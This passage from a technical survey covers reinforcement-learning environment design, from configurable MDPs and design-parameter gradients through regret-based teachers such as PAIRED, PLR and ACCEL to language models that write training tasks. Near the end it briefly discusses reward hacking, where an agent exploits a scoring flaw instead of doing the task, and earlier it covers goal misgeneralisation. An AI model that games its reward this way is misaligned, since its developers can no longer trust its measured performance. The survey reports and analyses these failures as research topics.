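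The equivalence holds when the transition probabilities can take any values, but real configurations seldom have this freedom. With that freedom, the agent at the crossroads would choose Good every time and earn 4.74, more than any $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9 allows. Metelli also points out that restricting the transitions makes the problem harder. With unrestricted transitions, a configurable MDP is in one respect easier than an ordinary MDP, because the equivalent problem is deterministic. When only certain models are allowed, Silva and colleagues proved in 2019 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

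Srivastava (2026), in *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a related reply. If the design parameter becomes part of the action, the policy can choose a different value in each state, whereas a real design has to stay the same in every state. In the example with states A, B and C, such a policy would set $\omega = 0$ in A and $\omega = 1$ in B and reach C 81% of the time, compared with 25% for the best fixed design.

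However, the objection still holds if the agent chooses the setting in its first action and the state records that choice. FastTD3 handled robot bodies this way in the comparison by Newatia and colleagues. The setting then stays constant, and the best policy in the larger MDP gives the joint optimum. At the crossroads, an exact solver would find a best return of 3.32 for $p = 0.3$ and 4.26 for $p = 0.9$, and pick the latter. The trap in the table therefore comes from searching in small steps, not from the problem itself. But an exact solver needs the best policy for every setting, and ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion settings.

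The remaining replies are practical. Metelli and colleagues argue that a single combined policy hides how much of an improvement came from the environment and makes it hard to restrict the configuration. Metelli's thesis adds that the two sides may have different controllers, that changing the environment may be costly and therefore rare, and that an agent often knows which settings it can change but not what they do. These are good reasons to keep the environment parameters separate, though they do not refute the objection. A designer can also limit those parameters to rule out bodies or layouts that no one should build.

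### A gradient for the environment parameters

SPMI requires knowledge of the available transition models. Ha's method needs only scores, but it learns a distribution over designs instead of improving one design directly. Srivastava proposed an intermediate method in July 2026. The Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem gives the direction in which to change a design parameter $\zeta$, and an algorithm can estimate this direction from experience without a model. Metelli and colleagues derived a gradient for transition models in 2018, but their formula contains the derivative of the transition probabilities, which a learner without a model does not have.

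A design parameter affects every step of an episode, and each step also changes where the later ones begin. The theorem separates these effects with two copies of the parameter. One copy, $\zeta$, governs only the current step, and the other, $\xi$, governs everything afterwards. Srivastava works with costs $c$ instead of rewards, so lower is better, and defines

$$Q_{\pi,\xi}(s, a, \zeta) = \sum_{s'} P_\zeta(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[c_\zeta(s, a, s') + \gamma V_{\pi,\xi}(s')\big]$$

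where $V_{\pi,\xi}(s')$ is the expected cost from $s'$ onwards. With the current design written as $\bar\zeta$, the gradient of the total expected cost $J$ is

$$\nabla_\zeta J \,\Big|_{\zeta = \bar\zeta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\zeta \Big( Q_{\pi,\bar\zeta}(s_t, a_t, \zeta) + \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \zeta)\; Q_{\pi,\bar\zeta}(s_t, a_t, \bar\zeta) \Big)\Big|_{\zeta=\bar\zeta}\right]$$

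The first term inside the brackets measures how a small design change alters the current step's cost and the probabilities of the next state, with the old design kept for all later steps. The second term accounts for the policy's change in behavior, since the policy may take the design as an input. Summing these one-step effects along a typical episode gives the full gradient. The proof differentiates the Bellman equation for a given policy and obtains an equation of the same form, with the one-step effect in place of the cost.

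The crossroads example provides a check, with rewards in place of costs. If the agent always picks $a$, its return is $4.74p$, so the derivative with respect to $p$ should be 4.74. Raising $p$ for a single visit changes the return at a rate of $\gamma = 0.9$, because the reward arrives one step later. The agent is at the crossroads at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the discounted number of visits is $1/(1 - 0.81)$, or 5.26. The product is $0.9 \times 5.26 = 4.74$.

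To estimate the first term, the algorithm trains a neural network to predict $Q$ with the design as one of its inputs. It adds a little random noise to the design at every step so that the network can learn how the current cost depends on the design, but it predicts future costs from the unperturbed design. This is easy in a simulator, but on physical equipment someone would have to move parts slightly between decisions. Srivastava leaves physical systems, with their reconfiguration costs and safety constraints, to future work.

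Srivastava tested the method on a simulated communication network in which 271 users send messages to one destination through five airborne relays. The design is the relays' ten coordinates, and the policy chooses each message's next hop. A hop costs the squared distance plus 0.2, and in some versions a message goes astray up to 15% of the time. Over 24 runs, the final cost was on average within 1.0% of that of an "oracle" with full access to the model. It was 3.4% below the cost of a score-function method, which learns a distribution over designs, as did Ha, and Schaff and colleagues.

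The oracle also follows gradients, so it can stop at a local optimum rather than the global one. When 10% of hops went astray, the new method's average cost was slightly lower than the oracle's (15.71 compared with 15.74). The result therefore shows that the estimated gradients are about as useful as exact ones on this network, but it doesn't show that the relays ended up in the best possible places. Srivastava has not yet proved that the algorithm converges.

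### When the simulator supplies derivatives

Some simulators are differentiable, which means that they can calculate how each step's outcome would change with the state, the action and the design. An optimiser can then trace the effect of a design parameter through a whole stretch of simulated time. Anand, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators*, use this in a method published in November 2026. They write the policy's parameters as $\phi$ and the design as $\theta$, and they allow the objective for the design, $J^D$, to differ from the one that trains the policy, $J^\pi$. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the policy that training produces for design $\theta$, the design gradient has two parts:

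$$\nabla_\theta J^D = \underbrace{\partial_\theta J^D}_{\text{policy held still}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\phi J^D \; \nabla_\theta \phi^*(\theta)}_{\text{policy adapts}}$$

If the two objectives differ at most by a cost that depends only on the design, the second part is zero. A small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on the objective it maximises, so how the policy would adapt does not matter for a small design step. For the same reason, the term for the policy's response disappears from Srivastava's formula when the policy is optimal for a version of the objective that also rewards randomness.

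This simplification does not remove the local optimum in the crossroads example. If the agent always has the best policy for the current $p$, its return is 4.74 times the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The return is 3.32 at $p = 0.3$, falls to 2.37 at $p = 0.5$ and rises to 4.26 at $p = 0.9$. Gradient ascent from any start below 0.5 therefore ends at $p = 0.3$.

Anand and colleagues tested the gradient method on simulated supply networks with 5 to 50 sites, where the design sets 15 to 150 capacities and the policy moves stock around. They compared it with Bayesian optimisation and an evolution strategy, which use only one score per design. After each method had tried 100 designs, the gradient method's score was 5.1% to 9.9% higher than that of Bayesian optimisation and 7.7% to 11.5% higher than that of the evolution strategy. With 5 sites, the gradient method improved on the common starting design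 by 146 points, compared with 103 for Bayesian optimisation and 77 for the evolution strategy. With 50 sites, it improved by 955 points, compared with 95 and 82. A gradient gives a separate signal for every capacity, so the method's performance suffers less as the number of capacities grows.

The second part of the gradient mattered in another experiment, where the design objective also penalised unmet orders, which the policy's reward ignored. With 20 sites, the full gradient gained 1,259 points, compared with 438 without that part. The full gradient did better in all 15 trials at each size tested, but in its standard form it took 4 to 12 times as long per design.

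The method needs continuous design parameters and smooth dynamics, so collisions or on-off switches require smoothed approximations. Srivastava's method also needs continuous design parameters, and the costs and transition probabilities must vary smoothly with them. It does not need a simulator that supplies derivatives, but it has to learn from noisy samples what such a simulator would calculate. Neither method is guaranteed to reach the joint optimum. Anand and colleagues recommend searching broadly first and then using gradients. When they started from the evolution strategy's best designs, the full gradient improved the average score by a further 58% to 99%.

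### When the configurator has a different objective

The joint optimum is a sensible goal only if everyone involved wants to maximize the same return. *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) gives the configurator its own reward function. In the paper's example, a supermarket owner arranges the shelves for profit, while the customers want to buy the essentials and leave quickly.

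Suppose the configurator at the crossroads earns 1 whenever the agent leaves Bad. The configurator's return is highest, at 4.26, when $p = 0.9$ and the agent always picks $b$. But at that setting the agent would pick $a$, which leaves the configurator with 0.47. At $p = 0.3$ the agent picks $b$, and the configurator earns 1.42. If these are the only two settings, a configurator that anticipates the agent's response therefore chooses 0.3, and the agent's own return drops from 4.26 to 3.32.

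This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which replaces the joint optimum. The configurator moves first and picks the environment that is best for itself, given that the agent will respond with its own best policy. (When the policy is chosen first and the environment responds, the corresponding concepts are performative optimality and performative stability.) If several policies are equally good for the agent, the configurator's return may depend on which one the agent adopts, so the definition needs a rule for ties. The strong version assumes the agent adopts the one that is best for the configurator, and the weak version assumes it adopts the one that is worst.

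A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing alone, would be a weaker standard. Even with a shared reward, the pair $b$ and $p = 0.3$ in the first table is a Nash equilibrium, although both sides would earn more at the joint optimum.

An owner who does not know what customers want has to try out arrangements and watch. Ramponi and colleagues measure the configurator's regret, which is the total return it loses over all episodes by not using its best configuration from the start. A standard method, UCB1, treats each configuration as an option with an unknown average return, and its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Ramponi and colleagues' first algorithm also uses the agent's actions. For each configuration, it records the first action it sees the agent take in each state at each time step. Where it has not yet seen an action, it assumes the one that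 would suit the configurator best. It then tries the configuration that looks best under these assumptions. One observation for each configuration, state and time step is enough, so the total regret stays below a fixed limit however many episodes are run.

That limit can be very high because it is proportional to $M H^3 S^2 \rho$, where $M$ is the number of configurations, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, and $\rho$ a factor that equals 1 if the agent never randomises. With 10 configurations, 20 steps, 100 states and $\rho = 1$, the product is 800 million, while the configurator can lose at most 20 in a single episode. The algorithm also uses UCB1's estimates, so its guarantee is never worse than UCB1's. A second algorithm also receives noisy observations of the agent's rewards. Because these rewards are the same in every configuration, what the configurator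 learns in one helps it predict the agent's behaviour in the others, and under suitable conditions the limit no longer depends on $M$.

Both algorithms assume that the agent immediately responds to each new configuration with its best policy. But real customers need time to learn the layout of a rearranged shop. A configurator that records what they do on the first day may keep planning around habits they drop within a week.

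## A teacher that generates training levels for the agent

The automatic teacher that Metelli and colleagues tested shared its student's reward, so it could increase its reward by making the task easier. A training environment should instead produce a policy that works in other environments, and it isn't needed after training.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each setting of the parameters is called a level. The teacher is a program that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. The student trains on levels from this distribution, then the teacher returns a new distribution for the updated policy,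 and the cycle repeats. "Unsupervised" means that the developer decides which levels are possible but not which ones the student should practise.

The simplest teacher, known as domain randomisation, draws levels at random, regardless of how the student performs. But randomly scattered walls rarely form long corridors, so a student trained this way gets little practice with real mazes. A better teacher has to search for useful levels, and the levels it finds depend on how it is rewarded.

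### Why the teacher earns regret

Suppose a teacher can choose among three levels, and the student currently gets these returns:

| Level | Student's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Room with the goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that tries to minimize the student's return, like the adversary in a robust MDP, chooses the level with the walled-in goal. The student gets 0 there whatever it does, so it learns nothing, and the teacher never has a reason to choose another level. If the teacher is instead rewarded for the student's regret, it chooses the maze, because an impossible level has no regret when even the best policy fails, and a mastered level has almost none.

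The student tries to make the highest regret that any level can produce as low as possible. A policy that achieves this is a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$ is the gap between the best possible return in level $\theta$ and the return of policy $\pi$. Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule in 1951 for decisions with unknown probabilities.

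Minimax regret can also choose a different policy from the one with the highest average return. In an example by Dennis and colleagues, there are five levels, and a return of at least 75 counts as success. A cautious policy gets 75 in every level. Each of five other policies gets 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. The cautious policy has the lower average, 75 against 80, but its regret is never more than 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in the level it fails. The paper proves more generally that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap in return between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures, then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

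The argument against teachers that choose low-return levels assumes that they can choose impossible ones. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) removed impossible levels beforehand. They generated 6,000 kitchen layouts for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and used a path-finding program to check that players could reach everything they needed. Agents trained on layouts chosen for low returns were then better partners than agents trained on layouts chosen for high estimated regret. This was true on all five test layouts, where the agents cooked with a program that imitates human players. A developer who can filter out impossible levels may therefore not need regret, but many environments have no such check.

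### PAIRED: a second agent in place of the best policy

The best possible return in a new level is usually unknown. The algorithm that Dennis and colleagues propose, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), estimates it with a second learning agent, the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each play it several times.
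3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. A reinforcement learning update changes the teacher and the antagonist to raise this number, and the student to lower it.

The teacher and the antagonist have aligned incentives because the teacher is rewarded only if the antagonist can solve the level. An impossible level gives the antagonist and the protagonist the same score, so the teacher gets no reward.

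The teacher's reward also favors easy levels at first. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal after $M$ of $T$ allowed steps gets a reward of $1 - 0.9M/T$. With $T = 250$, the antagonist gets 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.55 in one that takes it 125. If the student fails at both mazes, the teacher gets a higher reward for the shorter one. The teacher's reward is therefore highest for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the student can't, so the teacher has to find harder levels as the student improves.

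In PAIRED, the student has a minimax-regret policy at any Nash equilibrium where the teacher and the antagonist also could not gain by changing their strategies together. The proof treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player whose gain is exactly the student's loss. In such a two-player game, the student's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst-case loss.

Without the condition about changing together, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. Suppose the teacher offers only empty rooms, and both agents cross them perfectly but neither can solve a maze. The teacher gains nothing by offering a maze, because the antagonist would fail there too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes, because it never meets one. No one can gain by changing alone, even though the student still can't solve a maze.

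Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Each learner improves in small steps against others that are also changing, so the learners can end up repeating a cycle. For example, a student that practises mazes with left turns may get worse at right turns. The teacher then switches to right turns, the student forgets left turns, and the teacher switches back. The teacher's task is also difficult because it places dozens of objects before it learns whether the level was good. In one version of the experiment, the teacher filled in the grid square by square, and the mazes its students solved had paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. This teacher probably produced too many impossible mazes at first, which gave it no regret to learn from.

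*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) reformulates the game so that its training algorithm can be proven to converge. The algorithm also beat earlier methods in two of three test environments. But the objective is nonconvex, so convergence does not guarantee that the student has found the best policy.

Despite these difficulties, PAIRED produced students that could solve some unfamiliar mazes. The teacher could place up to 50 walls on a 13 by 13 grid, and the student saw only a small area in front of it. Dennis and colleagues tested the students, without further training, in mazes designed by a person. In a maze called Labyrinth, students trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students of a low-return teacher and none for students trained with domain randomisation. In another, called Maze,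 PAIRED's students succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. These figures are rough, because each comes from 50 trials spread over five training runs.

### From POET to replaying and editing levels

An evolutionary method had already generated levels and solutions together. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) keeps a growing collection of obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, each paired with its own agent. It repeatedly mutates the courses and keeps new ones that seem neither too easy nor too hard. It trains each agent on its own course with a method close to Ha's, and periodically tests whether an agent from one course does better on another. These transfers were essential, and POET solved courses that the same optimiser could not solve from scratch or by practising on a direct sequence of easier versions. POET produces a set of specialists,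 whereas unsupervised environment design aims at one policy for all levels.

Later methods avoid training a teacher network. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED often drifted towards simple tracks in a car-racing task because those tracks happened to favour the antagonist. They instead used prioritised level replay, which generates random levels, estimates the student's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates for more practice. Selecting levels this way can adapt to changes in the student faster than a teacher network can learn to build different levels.

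In the original version of level replay, the student also learned from the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. If a share $p$ of the training levels comes from the regret-maximising store and the rest are random, then at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is within

$$2(1-p)(B^+ - B^-)$$

of the lowest achievable, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.2 at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing. The revised method, Robust PLR, therefore uses random levels only to measure regret and updates the policy only on replayed ones. The student learns from less data, but in the paper's experiments it did better on unfamiliar mazes and on copies of Formula 1 tracks.

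Random generation seldom produces a complicated level, so Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that edits existing levels, ACCEL, in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. ACCEL takes a level the student has just practised, makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing walls, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high. This works if similar levels have similar regret, because a small edit to a useful level is then likely to produce another useful level. The stored mazes started as empty rooms and became steadily more complex.

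The largest test maze was 51 squares wide, far larger than any training maze. Students trained with ACCEL solved it in 53% of trials, compared with 25% for Robust PLR, and all other methods failed. On obstacle courses that met POET's criteria for "extremely challenging", a single ACCEL agent succeeded 12% of the time and a Robust PLR agent 1%. ACCEL reached courses about as hard as POET's with less than 0.5% as many simulated steps. However, when Parker-Holder and colleagues rebuilt six of the courses that POET's specialists had solved, the ACCEL agents seldom completed them. Each POET specialist had to solve only one fixed course, while the ACCEL agents faced a new random version each time.

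### High regret with nothing left to learn

Even a teacher that knows the exact regret can stop being useful. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right branch. The goal is in one branch, but the student can't see which. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns -1. The student can only guess, so its average return is 0. A policy that knew the goal's location would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't lower it.

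Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a regret-maximising teacher offers only T-mazes. A student that guesses in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still satisfies the minimax-regret objective, because its worst regret is 1 and no policy can guarantee less. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

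The remedy is to solve a series of games. After the first equilibrium, the method removes the levels the teacher was using and fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them. The teacher then maximises regret over the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour everywhere else. Each further round keeps the earlier guarantee and never raises the worst regret among the remaining levels.

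In one test, the student must pick the one correct lever out of 64, and the teacher decides whether to reveal the answer. The reward for a right or wrong choice is 1 or −1 if the answer is revealed, and 10 or −10 if it is hidden. Guessing in a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret in a revealed level can't exceed 2, so the teacher almost always hides the answer. The student trained by Robust PLR with exact regret failed even when the answer was visible. The student trained by the refined method guessed equally well on hidden levels and was always right on revealed ones. In a robotics test with a similar problem, the Ant averaged 257 with the refined method and −50 with Robust PLR.

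Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain regret that training can't reduce, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that practical methods estimate regret badly, which can keep them from settling on levels with irreducible regret. The refined method also requires checking which situations could have arisen in earlier levels, which is easy in a small game but not in a complex world.

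### What the regret estimates actually measure

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common regret estimates, using a simulated robot that finds its way with distance sensors. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and computed both estimates for each level. MaxMC compares the highest return so far in a level with the return that the student's network predicts. Positive value loss averages the cases in which the student did better than predicted.

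MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, although regret should fall as the student succeeds more often. Positive value loss was so noisy that it gave high scores to many levels the student had already mastered. As a result, students spent much of their training on levels from which they could learn little more. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the network's predictions cause these problems, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return accurately.

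Sampling For Learnability scores a level by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on that level. The factor $p$ is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. The score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero for levels the student always or never solves. The method regularly tests the student on a few thousand random levels and keeps those with the highest scores. Half of each training batch comes from these levels, and the other half is random.

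This simple method beat the older ones in all four test environments. Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and compared the methods on the levels where each one's student did worst. In mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test levels, but the new one did clearly better on the worst sampled levels. In the single-robot task, a teacher that used near-exact regret and was restricted to solvable levels did as well as the new method. This suggests that the older methods' trouble came from their estimates of regret, not from regret itself.

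Learnability also has limitations. A student that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze gets the highest possible score although there is nothing to learn. The random half of each batch ensures that the student still sees other levels. The score also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and measuring success rates requires many extra trials. These take little time in a fast simulator but could take too long in a slow one.

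### Levels written as code

Most of these teachers adjust a short list of parameters, such as wall positions. A language model can instead write the program that defines a level, including its rules. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through a series of dungeons. (Other generators now write tasks for agents that are themselves language models.)

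The method, DiCode, first picks an existing level that the student passes at least half the time and whose successors, if any, the student passes less than a quarter of the time. The language model receives a description of this level and the student's success rates, then describes a new level in words. It then writes Python code for the starting world, the rules and the goal. DiCode discards code that crashes in a short test run. One fifth of all training still takes place in the real game.

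Early levels gave the student workbenches and extra equipment, and later ones removed them or added enemies. The student's average success rate in its training levels stayed near 50% throughout. The game rewards simple acts such as eating, and a student that collects these rewards may ignore a level's intended goal. The language model could then wrongly conclude that the level was too hard. DiCode therefore gives the student a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice its recent average return in the real game.

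After two billion steps, students trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.55 in unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training on random worlds. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which no other method did. Level replay and Sampling For Learnability gave no advantage over ordinary training here. Those two methods could choose only the terrain, while DiCode could change the starting equipment and the rules, so the comparison also reflects how much each teacher could change.

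Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| No parent level or information about the student | 41.12 |

When the teacher had no information about the student, training on the generated levels worked no better than ordinary training. Returns rose with the size of the language model, so newer models might do better.

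Among earlier code generators, OMNI-EPIC writes varied but separate tasks, and Eurekaverse writes terrain for robots. DiCode's contribution is to arrange levels into a sequence that leads towards one difficult game. It still relies on an existing game engine, so the language model can change combat rules but can't invent new physics, and each new game needs its own interface. DiCode also uses the learnability score, which Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge can be misleading for levels decided by chance. They suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing.

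### Can a regret-maximising teacher prevent the wrong goal?

A student may learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. The two policies behave the same in most training mazes, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates expertly to the corner.

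Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, argue that regret-based training can prevent this. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can do badly on the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the mouse that ignores the cheese loses on average at most one hundredth of the maximum return. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

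A regret-maximising teacher chooses levels by the student's regret, however rare those levels are. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the teacher can get a large regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. If the student can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and in any mixture of levels it meets after training.

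Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, with between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution, and then evaluated the students on distinguishing levels:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. Domain randomisation produced corner-seeking mice unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less.
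- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. Here 1% was enough even for domain randomisation.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test, where a misdirected mouse wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need. Domain randomisation again needed about 10%.

ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze with a separate program, was the most successful method. It avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. The regret-based teachers usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than chance, as the theory predicts.

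With a practical regret estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the keys-and-chests maze. The estimate uses the highest return the student has reached in a level. When chests are rare, the student seldom does well by luck, so the estimate misses much of the regret in the levels that matter. The guarantee therefore depends on regret, which Rutherford and colleagues found hard to estimate.

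Replacing regret with learnability might make the problem worse. A mouse that always runs to the corner never succeeds when the cheese is off its path, so these levels would have zero learnability despite their high regret. This is a conjecture, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one has yet studied learnability-based training in this setting.

The guarantee is also weaker when the student can't see the whole level, because some regret may then be unavoidable. If the teacher in Beukman and colleagues' example could add the cheese mazes to its T-mazes, a mouse that ignored the cheese could still be following a minimax-regret policy, provided its regret in the cheese mazes stayed below 1.

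Two further assumptions limit the method. First, the teacher must be able to produce distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Second, the reward must be correct in these unusual levels. If falling onto the exit counts as success in Ha's walking task, a regret-maximising teacher will select courses where the walker doesn't yet fall far enough to reach the exit, and train it to do so.

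## Language models that write and rebuild environments for agents

DiCode wrote levels for a game whose controls and scoring already existed. Many agents are now language models that call software tools to look up flights, edit spreadsheets or repair code. Most of these tasks have no ready-made environment for agents to practise in, but a second language model can write one because almost everything in it is text or code.

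An environment for an agent has to supply a task, tools, replies and a verifier. The task states the goal, and the tools are the actions open to the agent. The replies are what the agent sees after each action, so whatever produces them serves as the transition model. The verifier, a program or model that decides whether the agent has completed the task, sets the reward. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the price of an economy flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The agent guesses the airport codes and calls a flight-price tool, which replies that no route is available. The agent gives up, and the verifier returns a reward of 0. A better agent would have looked up the codes with another tool.

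Such an environment can be ordinary code or a neural network that generates responses as the agent acts. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the reliability of code and the open-endedness of neural networks. It also reports that researchers have good methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less to measure whether it is varied, complex or realistic.

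### Tasks the agent solves half the time

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, start with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. One copy is the agent. The other is the teacher, which they call an environment simulator, although it writes whole tasks instead of predicting the reply to each tool call. Both copies learn, and one training round goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes a batch of tasks, often $n$ variations on one theme. Each task includes the goal, a description of the tools, and a means of checking the answer, such as a small program or a reference answer.
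2. The agent attempts them. A tool call earns 1 if it matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise, while free text earns between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the reference answer.
3. If the agent succeeds $k$ times, its success rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and the teacher's reward is
$$R = \exp\big(-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2\big)$$
where $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of 50%.
4. The agent's update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely.
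5. The program drops batches with a success rate below 40% or above 60% from the teacher's update. It then trains the teacher to imitate its own remaining tasks, with a weight proportional to $\exp(R)$ for each. A penalty keeps the teacher close to the original model.
6. The agent's well-formed attempts go into a growing pool of training data, and the next round begins.

With $\beta = 10$, the teacher's reward is 1 for a batch with five successes in ten, 0.90 for six and 0.20 for nine. The cut-off in step 5 excludes the batch with nine from the teacher's update, and the weights of the other two differ by only 10%. So unless the reward curve is very sharp, selection depends mostly on the cut-off.

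Guo and colleagues justify the 50% target by showing that, under mild assumptions, the average squared size of the agent's update on a task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, up to constant factors, where $p$ is the true success rate. This quantity is largest at $p = 0.5$. It is the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues used for mazes, and it ranks tasks in the same order as the teacher's reward. Guo and colleagues also prove that the chance of ranking two tasks wrongly shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the guarantee is weak for small batches. To separate a task with a 50% success rate from one with 20%, with at most a 5% chance of error, their bound requires about 220 attempts.

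The agent solved 13.8% of the generated tasks at first, and between 40% and 60% for most of the training. Some of that rise must come from the agent's own improvement. The teacher's contribution is clearer in the length of the answers the tasks required, which grew from an average of 137 tokens to 204 by the sixth round, while the success rate was also rising. Guo and colleagues take the longer answers as a sign that the tasks became harder.

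They then tested the agent on five existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (using software tools) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 |

The average is higher than that of Llama 3.1 405B (47.9), a far larger model, but that model had no special training for these tasks. Two other comparisons are more informative about the method. GenEnv scored 12.3% higher than a version whose teacher wrote new tasks in every round but never learned from the results. It also had a slightly higher validation score (0.458 against 0.438) than training on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, although the fixed set contained about 3.3 times as much synthetic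 data.

Guo and colleagues report no signs of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. They cite smoothly rising training curves, but the curves would also rise smoothly if the agent were steadily getting better at exploiting a flaw. The gains on outside benchmarks are better evidence that the agent learned something useful.

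### Keeping old policies as the levels get harder

In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and the agent play a zero-sum game, so the teacher gains when the agent loses, unlike in GenEnv, where the teacher gains nothing from defeating the agent. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the levels and the policies as Python programs, so learning means rewriting a program instead of adjusting a neural network. The levels are mazes with locked doors, two-dimensional obstacle courses, and streets in the driving simulator CARLA.

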